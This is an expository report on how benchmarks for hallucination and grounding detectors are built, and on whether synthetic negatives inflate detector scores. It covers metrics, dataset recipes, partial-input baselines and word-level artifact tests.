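# Do synthetic negatives make hallucination and grounding detectors look better than they are?

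## What a detector's score is supposed to show

A grounding detector is a program that checks whether a source text supports a claim. The source may be a news article, a web page or a meeting transcript. The claim is usually a sentence, an answer or a summary that a large language model wrote from that source. Language models sometimes add details that their sources lack or garble the details they contain. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, and often call the programs hallucination detectors. Developers use these detectors to screen summaries and to check the output of retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and a model answers a question from them.

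Developers compare detectors by running them on a test set of source-claim pairs with correct labels. In many test sets, the unsupported claims are synthetic negatives, which someone made deliberately by editing a correct text or asking a language model to write a false one. Developers care about natural errors, the unsupported claims that models produce in ordinary work. A high score on synthetic negatives is evidence of good performance on natural errors only if the two are alike in whatever makes an error easy or hard to catch.

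### Support, entailment and truth

*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small detectors, defines the task as a function M(D, c) that returns 1 if document D supports claim c and 0 if it does not. A claim that contains several facts counts as supported only if the document supports all of them. One of the paper's examples is a summary sentence saying that some airlines regard weather and labour problems as beyond their control, while experts disagree. The sentence contains four facts, because the airlines' view and the experts' disagreement each cover both weather and labour. In the source interview, the expert concedes the point about weather and disputes only the one about labour. The claimed disagreement about weather is therefore unsupported, so the whole sentence counts as unsupported.

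The task closely matches an older one, natural language inference, which asks how a hypothesis relates to a premise. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) distinguishes entailment, where the hypothesis can be inferred from the premise; contradiction, where its negation can be inferred; and neutral, which covers every other case. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gathered some 570,000 such pairs. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photo and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave animals being outdoors as the entailment, puppies running to catch a stick as the neutral case and pets sitting on a couch as the contradiction. Even in this standard dataset,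 then, workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label they had been given.

In grounding detection, the source is the premise, the claim is the hypothesis, and only entailment counts as support. When *MiniCheck* borrows training data from natural language inference, it therefore maps both contradiction and neutral to "unsupported". This class combines two different failures, claims that conflict with the source and claims that add something the source doesn't mention. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, had people label nearly 18,000 responses from six language models and found that additions were considerably more common than conflicts, especially in question answering. A test set made only by swapping one name or number for another would consist mostly of conflicts.

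Support also differs from truth. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) describes a news article that mentions only "Mr Juncker" and a machine summary that calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The title and first name are correct, but neither is in the article. The team checked 2,838 names, dates and other entities in 800 summaries by one model and found that 15.5% were unsupported but true, while 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. A grounding detector should flag both groups. Niu and colleagues follow that rule, but mark the possibly true cases separately so that users with other needs can set them aside. A claim can also be supported by a source that is wrong, so a perfect grounding detector would pass some false claims and flag some true ones.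 A general-purpose model that can identify Mr Juncker may well accept his added title, which counts as a miss by the grounding standard.

### Where the errors come from

Natural errors are the obvious material for a test set, but they are expensive to collect. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give four reasons for manufacturing errors instead: natural ones are infrequent, appear unpredictably, vary from model to model and are costly to annotate. Niu and colleagues paid annotators $25 an hour, had two of them label every response and called for a third review where the two differed considerably. The 2023 version of GPT-4 made an error in only 48 of 989 answers to questions. At that rate, people must read about 2,060 answers, twice each, to collect 100 errors. The much weaker Llama-2-7B erred in 510 of the 989, so about 200 answers would be enough, but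 the test set would then contain the errors of a model that few developers would choose today. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts checked 1,161 peer reviews of conference papers against the papers and found 20 hallucinations by reviewers, or 1.7%.

Human readers also make mistakes. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) gave 18 annotators two rounds of training, but an individual annotator was still right only about 77% of the time. The team collected up to six labels per sentence.

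Manufacturing an error avoids most of this work. Someone who changes a date knows that the claim is now wrong and where the error is, and can produce as many obvious or subtle errors as the test needs. Chen and colleagues consider this control over the labels partly illusory, because a model sometimes writes a correct answer when told to write a false one, and the supposedly correct half of the set may contain natural errors that nobody looked for. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) defends the practice on practical grounds. It grants that synthetic errors may not follow the distribution of natural ones, but argues that a team early in development has few natural errors to work with and that developers routinely write artificial test cases for other purposes. This defence is stronger when a detector fails the test than when it passes. Missing a correctly labelled synthetic error is a real weakness,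 but a detector that catches it may still miss natural errors.

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks and detectors, sorts errors by origin into natural, semi-natural and synthetic. The RAGTruth collection contains natural errors. In one example, the source passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A model asked to explain how to prepare for an ultrasound advised booking between 20 and 32 weeks for the best pictures. The 20-to-32-week range is in the source, but the model attached it to the wrong statement.

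Semi-natural errors are genuine model errors that researchers provoke by changing the conditions under which the model answers. The PsiloQA benchmark withholds the context a model needs to answer a question, and the model makes up an answer. The researchers don't choose the error, but this method makes such errors far more common than in ordinary use. Synthetic errors are produced by editing text directly or by instructing a model to write them. For HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, a language model wrote false answers on request.

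### Reading the scores

Suppose a detector rates each claim as high, medium or low suspicion, and a developer runs it on 100 unsupported and 100 supported claims.

| Suspicion | Unsupported claims | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 2 |
| Middle | 20 | 8 |
| Low | 20 | 90 |

If high and middle suspicion both raise an alarm, the detector flags 80 of the unsupported claims and 10 of the supported ones. Its recall, the share of unsupported claims that it flags, is 0.80. Its false-alarm rate, the share of supported claims that it flags, is 0.10. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracies on the two classes, is (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. All three figures depend on the threshold the developer chooses. If only high suspicion raises an alarm, recall falls to 0.60, the false-alarm rate to 0.02 and balanced accuracy to 0.79.

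AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on where the line is drawn. It is the probability that a random unsupported claim gets a higher suspicion than a random supported one, with a tie counting as half. The table's 100 unsupported and 100 supported claims form 10,000 pairs. The unsupported claim ranks higher in 7,680 of them and ties in 2,080, so the AUROC is (7,680 + 1,040) / 10,000 = 0.872. Random guessing again scores 0.5. For a detector that only answers yes or no, AUROC equals (1 + recall − false-alarm rate) / 2, which is the balanced accuracy.

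Papers also report precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Unlike the measures above, these two depend on how common errors are. On the toy set, with the more generous alarm, precision is 80/90, or 0.89, and F1 is 0.84. If we run the same detector, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, on 1,000 claims of which only 50 lack support, it flags 40 of the 50 and 95 of the other 950. Precision drops to 40/135, or 0.30, and F1 to 0.43.

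The literature uses the word "negative" in two opposite ways. *MiniCheck* lists unsupported claims under "Neg", following the entailment tradition. Chen and colleagues call the same examples positive, as detection papers often do, because hallucinations are what the detector is meant to find. The phrase "synthetic negative" follows the entailment usage, so a negative is an example whose claim the source does not support, and recall is the share of negatives that the detector flags. Recall, precision and F1 depend on which convention is used, but balanced accuracy does not.

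### Why a score on synthetic negatives can be too high

This report asks how much higher a detector scores on synthetic negatives than on natural errors, using the same metric, and what accounts for the gap. Belikova and Rykov treat every score as a property of the detector and benchmark together, so the answer may differ from pair to pair. There are three possible explanations for the gap, and more than one can apply at once.

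The label may leak through surface cues, which are properties of the text, such as length or a favourite word, that predict the label without any comparison of meaning. If the model that writes false answers about ultrasounds tends to write longer sentences than the people who wrote the true ones, a detector could flag long answers and ignore the passage. This shortcut fails wherever the cue is absent. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that on HaluEval, a simple measure of word overlap between the false answer and the correct one reaches an AUROC of 0.98. This shows how well wording separates the two classes, but not whether a particular detector relies on it, because a detector in use has no correct answer to compare with.

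The manufactured errors may also be easier to detect. If "17 weeks" in an answer about ultrasounds is changed to "40 weeks", a detector only has to notice that the number 40 is not in the source. The detector is comparing the claim with the source, but its success is weak evidence that it would catch the natural ultrasound error, where every number is in the source and the answer is wrong about what the numbers describe. In this case the score overstates how well the detector checks claims against the source, whereas a detector that relies on a shortcut may not be checking them at all.

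The remaining explanation is that the two test sets differ in labels, domain or frequency of errors. Teams disagree about whether Mr Juncker's title counts as an error, and the texts range from short encyclopaedia passages to long medical documents. A difference in frequency alone can produce a wide gap in F1, as the toy example shows, and it seems to have done so in practice. A general model that Chen and colleagues prompted to act as judge had an F1 of 0.825 on HaluEval, where half the answers are false, and 0.617 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, where fewer than a third are. Measured by AUROC, the natural errors in RAGTruth were no harder for the judge to detect than the synthetic ones in HaluEval, with scores of 0.825 and 0.815 respectively.

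### Trained and prompted detectors

Which explanation is more likely depends on how the developer built the detector. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, LLM-AggreFact's public ranking of detectors, describes two general approaches. A developer can ask a general language model whether the document supports the claim, or use a smaller model trained specifically for this task or a related one.

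A detector trained on synthetic negatives can learn any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to meaning. If the test set was made the same way, the detector can use the same features there, and the score will not show whether it has done so. Qiu and colleagues found that fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, helped models recognise particular patterns of hallucination, but the gains did not carry over stably to data from elsewhere. This failure is not inevitable. The best *MiniCheck* detector was trained on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from natural language inference. On ten human-labelled datasets without injected errors, it averaged a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Its synthetic data can pair the same claim with a document that supports it and with one that does not, so the claim's wording is a poor guide to the label.

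A general model used with only a prompt has had no such training on the quirks of one editing process. If its score on synthetic negatives is too high, a more likely cause is that the errors are easy to detect. Another is shared writing style, because the model judging a text may belong to the same family as the model that wrote it and may respond to the text's style as well as its content. Qiu and colleagues used models from several families to write their errors to limit this kind of bias. The two approaches differ less once a developer puts labelled examples into the prompt, because a model can pick up cues from those as well.

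Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of detector on the same data. Their prompted judge scored about the same on both benchmarks, but a model they fine-tuned separately for each had an AUROC of 0.999 on HaluEval and 0.871 on RAGTruth. The trained model could have scored higher on HaluEval because it learned that benchmark's cues. It could also have done so because training makes HaluEval's kind of errors easy to catch, or because HaluEval gave it more than three times as many examples to learn from.

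## Inspecting how the negatives were made

An auditor can start to explain a near-perfect score, such as the fine-tuned model's on HaluEval, by reading how the benchmark's makers produced the false answers. Every method leaves traces. Some are visible in the claim alone, such as an odd word or an unusual length. Others are visible only when the claim is compared with the source, but can be found without understanding the source, such as a year it never mentions. A trace reveals the label only if it is more common in one class than in the other, so the supported claims need as much scrutiny as the unsupported ones.

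Researchers still use manufactured errors. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on about 90,000 synthetic examples covering 11 types of error.

### Swapping and negating by rule

In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) built training data for FactCC, a detector for news summaries, from CNN and Daily Mail articles. Their program picks a random sentence from an article and labels it a supported claim. It makes more supported claims by back-translation, in which translation software turns the sentence into another language, such as French or Chinese, and then back into English. This changes the wording but should keep the meaning.

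The program then makes four kinds of edit to both the originals and the paraphrases, and labels the results unsupported. It swaps a name for another name from the same article, or a number for another number. It replaces a pronoun with one of the same grammatical form, so that "his estranged wife" becomes "your estranged wife". It also adds "not" or "n't" after an auxiliary verb such as "was", or removes an existing negation. Finally, it duplicates or deletes random words in both supported and unsupported examples, to imitate glitches in the output of summarisation models. This produced 1,003,355 examples, 50.2% of them unsupported.

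Several of these choices block shortcuts. The new name comes from the article, so a detector can't catch the swap by checking whether the name occurs there. Stutters and translated phrasing appear in both classes, so a detector can't use either to infer the label.

Other traces remain. The software that finds the names puts people, places and institutions into a single group, so any of them can replace any other. In one of the paper's own examples, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux". A reader can tell this is wrong without seeing the article, because a coach is a person and Bordeaux is a city. "Your estranged wife" is similarly out of place in a news report. Negation probably leaves a fainter trace. Most news sentences are affirmative, so the program will add "not" more often than it removes it, and negated sentences will be more common in the unsupported class.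 Exact copying is also a cue, because only unedited sentences match the article word for word, apart from the random noise.

Natural errors can also look wrong on their own. In one real machine summary from the FactCC test set, Angela Moore is at home "enjoying time with his grandchildren". The article was about the musician B.B. King, and Moore was a publicist. The mismatched pronoun is a sign of the error, and a detector can legitimately use it. Another real summary calls a quadriplegic man Nyia Parler, which is his mother's name, and nothing in the claim itself shows the mistake. Signs like the pronoun become a problem when they are much more common in a dataset than in ordinary output.

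The rules produced only FactCC's training data. For the test, Kryściński and colleagues labelled 503 sentences from real summaries by hand, so the detector could not raise its score by recognising traces of the edits it was trained on. They found that most of its remaining mistakes involved common-sense errors in the summaries, which are easy for people to spot but hard to write rules for.

### Asking for false answers and keeping the more plausible one

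A language model can produce errors that no simple rule covers. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, used ChatGPT to write 30,000 false texts, 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and summarisation. For each question, they gave ChatGPT a background passage and the right answer and told it to write a plausible but wrong answer. They did this once with a single long prompt and once with instructions spread over a conversation, which gave two false candidates per question.

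ChatGPT then chose between the two false candidates. Its prompt gave worked examples in which the right choice was the true answer, then listed the two candidates and told it to select the correct one. Since both were supposed to be false, the team expected ChatGPT to pick the one that looked more correct.

This filter selects the candidate that ChatGPT finds more plausible. It compares two ChatGPT answers with each other, not with the true answer, so it can't remove a trait that both share. If both are full sentences, for instance, the winner will be a full sentence, however short the true answer is. The filter also doesn't select for errors that ChatGPT would make when trying to answer correctly. It may also add labelling mistakes, because if one candidate happens to be true, a good judge will choose it and it will enter the benchmark as a false answer.

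The problem is clearest in the length of the answers. The true answers come from HotpotQA, an existing question-answering dataset, and can be as short as "Conservative". The prompt limited a false answer to about five more words than the true one. That limit is tight for a 50-word summary, but it allows a six-word false answer when the true answer is one word. ChatGPT also didn't always stay within the limit. In one example, the question is which city contains two office towers, and both are in New York City according to the passage. The false answer is a 13-word sentence that places them in Albany.

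The labels don't always match the definition of grounding either. For 5,102 of the 10,000 false answers to questions, ChatGPT was instructed to be too general or too specific. "A highway in Kentucky" is a poor answer to a question that asks which highway, but the passage may well support it. If it does, a detector that accepts the answer is correct about grounding, but the benchmark counts this as an error.

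Li and colleagues found that ChatGPT classified only 62.59% of the question-answering examples correctly, and suggested that the false answers closely resemble the true ones. But ChatGPT had not been trained on the dataset, and the test prompt left out the background passage. Adding retrieved knowledge raised its accuracy to 76.83%. The word-overlap measure in *PARALLAX* and Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned detector both separated true from false answers almost perfectly. A low score from a prompted judge is therefore weak evidence that a dataset has no cues, because the judge may never have learned to use them.

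HaluEval also has a natural part, which users can easily confuse with the rest. Three people labelled each of 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses to general requests and found hallucinations in 977. The team had picked requests on which three ChatGPT responses agreed least, so even this part overrepresents requests likely to produce errors.

### Editing a correct answer

Small edits to a correct answer should leave fewer differences in style. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) introduced a detector of the same name and a benchmark, HaluBench. HaluBench uses such edits for some of its parts and borrows the others.

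| Part of HaluBench | Examples | Unsupported | Origin of the unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 1,000 | 500 | GPT-4o edited correct answers |
| FinanceBench (company accounts) | 1,000 | 500 | GPT-4o edited correct answers |
| COVID-QA (research articles) | 1,000 | 500 | GPT-4o edited correct answers |
| PubMedQA (medical abstracts) | 1,000 | 500 | GPT-4o edited correct answers |
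| HaluEval, question answering | 10,000 | About half | ChatGPT wrote false answers on request |
| RAGTruth, test portion | 900 | 160 | Models made natural errors |

Four datasets contain edits: DROP, COVID-QA, PubMedQA and FinanceBench. A note beside the paper's results lists only the first three, but the description of the method includes FinanceBench, and an edited FinanceBench answer appears among the examples.

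Natural errors make up only about 2% of the unsupported answers. The headline figure is the plain average of six accuracies, so the RAGTruth part, which contains the natural errors, counts for only one-sixth of it. RAGTruth also has a different balance of supported and unsupported answers, so a program that never flags anything would score 82.2% there, compared with 50% on each edited part. The larger Lynx detector scored 80.2% on RAGTruth.

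Ravi and colleagues made each edit by giving GPT-4o the question, the correct answer and the evidence, and asking for a subtle change that would make the answer wrong but still plausible. The edits can be very good. For a DROP question about which football team kicked the longest field goal, the edited answer is "Rams". The Rams' longest kick was 41 yards, while the Chiefs made one from 42. The word "Rams" doesn't reveal the error, and the team's name is in the source, so a detector has to find the kicks and compare them.

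Other edits are easier to spot. A FinanceBench question asks for a ratio of revenue to assets, rounded to two decimal places, and the unsupported answer is "3.7%". A percentage with one decimal place doesn't fit the request, whatever the accounts contain. In the PubMedQA example, the unsupported answer denies that childhood blood pressure predicts adult hypertension. If GPT-4o often makes medical conclusions unsupported by negating them, "not" becomes a cue here, as in FactCC. The team ran GPT-4o at temperature zero, where a model picks the most probable token at each step, which may make such habits more regular.

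Experts checked 50 examples from each edited part, and their agreement with the labels averaged about 94%. This supports the accuracy of the labels but does not test for cues, because a correctly labelled answer can still be obviously odd.

Half of Lynx's 2,400 training examples contained answers edited in the same way. On the four edited parts, the larger Lynx scored 8 to 17 percentage points higher than the general model the team built it from, but on RAGTruth it scored lower, at 80.2% compared with 83.8%. It may have learned patterns in GPT-4o's edits. Training on a set where half the answers are false may also have made it label too many answers false on RAGTruth, where 18% are.

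### Replacing words and inserting errors

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation*, made HADES by replacing words in Wikipedia articles. They left the first two sentences of each passage unchanged and replaced some of the later words with suggestions from BERT, a language model that fills in blanks. They excluded the original word from BERT's suggestions. They made 20 versions of each passage and kept the most predictable one, as measured by GPT-2, another language model. This favours fluent text and should remove many clashes like "coach Bordeaux".

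At least four people compared each replacement with the original, rather than assuming that every replacement was an error. Changing labourers "working in" factories to "employed by" factories keeps the meaning, so it counts as supported. BERT therefore chose the words in both classes, so the classes do not differ in authorship.

Even so, the kind of word replaced predicts the label. More than 90% of the replaced names and similar entities counted as hallucinations, while about two-thirds of the replaced verbs did not. A verb often has a near-synonym, but a different name usually refers to someone else. These proportions held even though the team removed many obvious name and date swaps, along with examples that an earlier detector found easy. Treating both classes alike removes traces of the process, but it can't remove patterns like this one, which come from language itself.

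HADES also tests a different task from grounding, because its detectors never see the original article. In one passage, "died" was changed to "born", so a cyclist who raced from 1985 to 1987 is said to have been born in 1992. A detector is supposed to catch this from the rest of the passage. Errors that can be detected without the source are a weakness in a grounding benchmark, but HADES depends on them.

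*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) made negatives for a detector called FAVA by inserting errors into longer texts. ChatGPT first rewrote Wikipedia passages as blog posts, tweets and other genres. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then inserted six types of error, one type at a time, with an average of about three errors per passage. Because a model wrote both the correct and the incorrect statements in each passage, comparing them is fairer than comparing human answers with model answers.

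The synthetic errors can still differ from real ones in two ways. GPT-4 inserted the invented and unverifiable statements into ChatGPT's prose, so a change of style could reveal them. Each of the six error types also makes up about 15% of the synthetic errors, whereas wrong entities alone made up 48.3% of the errors the team labelled in real responses from three models. One of the six types is the subjective statement, such as calling Lionel Messi the best player in the world, which a detector can recognise from the word "best". The synthetic errors were used only for training, and the test set, FavaBench, consists of the real responses.

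### One sentence through the recipes

An invented example makes the traces easier to compare. The source sentence is "Maria Keller has run the Lindau ferry museum since 1987", from an article that also mentions the town of Bregenz. The two recipes that need a question use "Since when has Keller run the museum?", and the supported answer is "1987".

| Recipe | Edit | Resulting claim | Possible cue | Visible without the source? |
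|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC, entity swap | Swap the person for a place | Bregenz has run the Lindau ferry museum since 1987. | A town in a person's role | Yes |
| FactCC, negation | Add "n't" after "has" | Maria Keller hasn't run the Lindau ferry museum since 1987. | More negations in the unsupported class | Yes, as a tendency over many examples |
| HaluEval | Write a plausible false answer | She has run it since 1992. | A sentence where the true answer is one word | Yes |
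| HaluBench | Change the answer subtly | 1978 | A year that the source lacks | No |
| HADES | Replace "museum" with another word | Maria Keller has run the Lindau ferry company since 1987. | The replaced word is not a verb | Yes, as a tendency over many examples |
| FAVA | Insert an opinion | Maria Keller has run the Lindau ferry museum, the finest on the lake, since 1987. | A superlative | Yes |

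The HaluBench claim contains no sign that it was edited, but a program that only searches the source for the number would catch it. That kind of search would miss the FactCC name swap, because Bregenz is in the article, although the claim looks wrong to anyone who reads it. An auditor who tests only for cues in the claim, or only for words missing from the source, would therefore miss one of the two flaws. Neither test would catch the natural ultrasound error in RAGTruth, which attaches a range of weeks to the wrong statement.

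### The supported claims

In HaluEval, the supported answers and summaries come from existing datasets, and ChatGPT wrote all the unsupported ones. A classifier that recognises ChatGPT's prose can therefore get most labels right without reading the source. This doesn't help in practice, where a model writes both the supported and the unsupported claims, and the classifier might flag nearly all of them.

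The difference in HaluBench is smaller, because an edited answer keeps much of the original wording. But in the parts with edited answers, GPT-4o never touched the supported ones. If GPT-4o corrects a spelling mistake or adds a full stop while changing a fact, neat writing becomes a sign that an answer is false. The supported and edited answers also come from separate samples, so the set does not systematically pair edited answers with their originals.

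A benchmark of natural errors avoids this contrast because the same models write both classes. But a detector could still use a model's style to guess the label if some models err more often than others. In RAGTruth, for example, Llama-2-7B erred far more often than GPT-4.

The obvious remedy is to put both classes through the same process. FactCC does this with paraphrases and noise, and HADES does it with word replacements. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses* (Zhang, Gangal et al.) rewrites a system's responses to make both the faithful and the hallucinated examples.

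The labels on supported claims may also be wrong. In a worked example from HaluEval's summarisation prompt, the "right" summary has someone finding a neglected chameleon in Cardiff Bay. The document mentions Marl Park but not Cardiff. Like Mr Juncker's title, the detail may be true but is unsupported. A dataset that labels such summaries as supported penalises a careful detector for flagging them.

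### Questions for a dataset card

A dataset card is the short description that accompanies a published dataset. It can help an auditor find the recipe, but later accounts of a benchmark are not always reliable. *aiXamine* (2025), a system for testing language models, describes HaluEval's task examples as responses chosen for their low similarity to one another. In the original paper that step applies only to the 5,000 general requests. Belikova and Rykov list FavaBench among the synthetic benchmarks, although Mishra and colleagues inserted errors only into their training data. The answers to these questions should therefore come from the original paper or, better, from the data:

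- Who or what wrote the supported claims, and who or what wrote the unsupported ones?
- Did every step, including paraphrasing, noise, length limits and clean-up, apply to both classes?
- Does each edited claim appear alongside its unedited version?
- If a filter chose the examples, which model did the choosing, and what was it told to prefer?
- Which parts come from older datasets, and how many natural errors does each part contain?
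- What share does each type of error have, and how does that compare with the output of current models?
- Did people check the labels of both classes, and on how many examples?
- Are the manufactured errors in the training set, the test set or both, and did the same recipe produce them?
- Does the detector receive the source during the test?

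## Measuring how much of the label can be read without the source

The recipe used to make a benchmark's negatives suggests which traces to expect, but not how strong they are. An extra "n't" could be rare, or it could give away half the labels. A partial-input baseline measures this by training a classifier on the claims and their labels, without ever showing it the source. Whether a claim is supported depends on the source, so this classifier should do no better than guessing. If it does, the claims alone reveal something about the label.

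### Running the baseline

An auditor needs only the benchmark and some ordinary classifiers:

1. Delete the source from every example and keep the claim and its label. If the benchmark includes questions, run the test once with the question and once without.
2. Divide the examples into training and test portions by source document, so that all claims about one document fall on the same side.
3. Train a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a claim and ignores their order, and a neural classifier such as a fine-tuned BERT.
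4. Score both on the test portion and compare the results with the majority rate, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label.
5. List the words, phrases and other properties, such as length, that best predict the label.

The split by document matters because many benchmarks use a document more than once. If "1987" appears in training as the true answer to a question, a classifier can reject "1978" from memory when the same question appears in the test. The auditor would then mistake a memorised fact for a cue in the writing. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026), a benchmark that covers program code, software output and documents, splits its data this way.

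An auditor can read the cues directly from a bag-of-words model. A neural model also picks up word order and phrasing, but it may flag a false claim because of facts learned in its earlier training.

The majority rate is 50% on a balanced set but can be much higher on an unbalanced one, such as HaluBench's RAGTruth part, where it is 82.2%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because always giving the same answer scores 50% on any set. With either measure, the result is a minimum for how much of the label can be read without the source, since a better classifier might find more. The result describes the dataset rather than any detector tested on it.

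### Cues that people leave

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran this kind of test on SNLI, the caption-based dataset by Bowman and colleagues, and on MultiNLI, a successor that covers more genres. Their classifier saw only the words and word pairs in each hypothesis. It picked the right one of three labels for 67.0% of the SNLI test examples and 53.9% of the MultiNLI ones, compared with majority rates of about 35%. (They also used its mistakes to mark off a harder subset of each test set.)

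Negations such as "nobody" and "never" pointed to contradiction, and generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment. Neutral hypotheses often added a vague modifier, such as "tall" or "sad", or a purpose for the action. They also tended to be longer. Their median length was nine words, while 60% of the entailed hypotheses had seven or fewer. Workers probably picked up some of these habits from the sample answers in their instructions, such as the one about puppies running to catch a stick.

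Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets and beat the majority rate on six. The largest gain was on SNLI, where the classifier scored 69.0% against a majority rate of 34.3%. Gains were generally smaller where nobody had written a hypothesis to fit a label, but labels can still leak without a human writer. On one such dataset, which researchers had converted from another task with templates, the classifier scored 86.6%, against a majority rate of 65.4% and a previous best result of 80.6%.

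On the other four datasets, the classifier gave the most common label every time. All four have about 10,000 examples or fewer, while the six that leaked have at least 25,000. The classifier may have had too little data to learn the cues. Many grounding benchmarks are just as small, so a baseline's failure to find cues in a few thousand examples is weak evidence that there are none.

FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, is closer to grounding. Its annotators made false claims by altering true ones, and each claim comes with evidence that supports it, refutes it or is not enough to decide. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT, trained on the claims alone, predicted 61.7% of the labels correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A leading system that read the evidence scored only about eight points higher. Many of the cues in the claims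 were negations that the annotators had used to make a claim false. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" and 88% of those of "failed to" were in refuted claims.

BERT could also have used general knowledge. Anyone who knows that Telemundo broadcasts in Spanish can reject the claim that it is an English-language network without reading the evidence. To estimate how much this helped, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler neural classifier twice, once starting from word vectors that encode how words are used in a large body of text and once from random vectors. The scores were 57.3% and 54.1%, so most of the advantage over guessing remained without the pretrained vectors. The version with random vectors could still have learned some facts from the training claims, but the wording of the claims seems to be the main source of the leak.

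*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports results for the two-label version of the task, which is more like grounding. With the claims that lacked enough evidence removed, a claim-only classifier scored 79.1%, and one that also read the evidence scored 92.2%. The paper attributes the leak to the artificial way FEVER's claims were made and considers it a worse problem than the biases in datasets of naturally occurring claims. Those datasets leak too, and on two of them the claim alone gave better results than the claim plus the accompanying text, which in those datasets is not evidence.

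### When a language model writes the claims

In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested whether language models write more varied claims than hurried crowd workers. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral the same instructions that SNLI's workers had received. Each model wrote one hypothesis per label for a third of SNLI's training premises, about 134,000 hypotheses in all. The researchers then trained a BERT classifier on each set of hypotheses, without the premises, and tested it on every set.

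| Author of the training hypotheses | Tested on human workers | Tested on Llama-2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama-2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

The classifier scored 86% to 96% when trained and tested on a single model's hypotheses, and 72% when trained and tested on the human ones. The models repeated themselves far more than the people did. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of its total. The phrase is a safe way to contradict almost any caption, because someone in a photo of a hike or a street market, for example, is not swimming. The models also copied words from their instructions. In Llama-2's text, "someone" and "catch" became signs of a neutral label, and both words appear in the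 prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis.

Incorrect labels do not explain the leak. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 examples from each set and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of those in the human set. GPT-4's hypotheses had the most accurate labels and were also the easiest to classify without the premise. The study is limited to unfiltered output, while many benchmark makers filter theirs.

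The cues also partly carry over from one author to another. Every score in the table is well above the one-third expected from guessing, and the classifier trained on human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's text than on human text. In an extended version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) found that ten words were enough for over 60% accuracy on each model's hypotheses. Classifiers that used only 50 words still did better than guessing on other models' text.

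This limits what can be learned from a common safeguard, testing detectors on errors from a different model. *HalluPeer* trained detectors on errors that one model had inserted into peer reviews, then tested them on errors from two other models. On the main task, F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so the detectors do not depend much on quirks of the original model. They could still depend on habits that all three models share, or on the error types and instructions, which stayed the same.

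### Testing one word at a time

A classifier's score gives the size of the leak, and a simple statistical test can help to find its causes. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from the assumption that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding. For each word, they compare the share of its occurrences that carry a given label with that label's base rate, its share in the dataset as a whole:

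z = (observed share − base rate) / standard error

The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the base rate and n is the number of times the word occurs. It measures how far the share would typically differ from the base rate by chance.

In GPT-4's hypotheses, "swimming" occurs 16,281 times, and 92% of those occurrences are in contradictions. With three equally common labels, the base rate is one third. The standard error is √(0.333 × 0.667 / 16,281), or about 0.0037, so z = (0.92 − 0.333) / 0.0037, or about 159. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, enough for many to pass the usual 1% significance test by chance, so they divided the 1% level by the number of words. With that correction, a word needs a z of about 5 to count as a cue, far less than the 159 for "swimming".

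The test depends on both how often a word occurs and the share of those occurrences that have a given label. A word that occurs ten times, always in contradictions, has a z of 4.5 and just misses the threshold. One that occurs 20,000 times, 36% of them in contradictions, has a z of 8 and passes, although it is nearly useless by itself for guessing a label. The weak signals from common words like this add up. In SNLI, the words with the strongest evidence of a link to the neutral label were "for" and "to", which a ranking by share alone would miss. An auditor should therefore report the share and the count alongside z.

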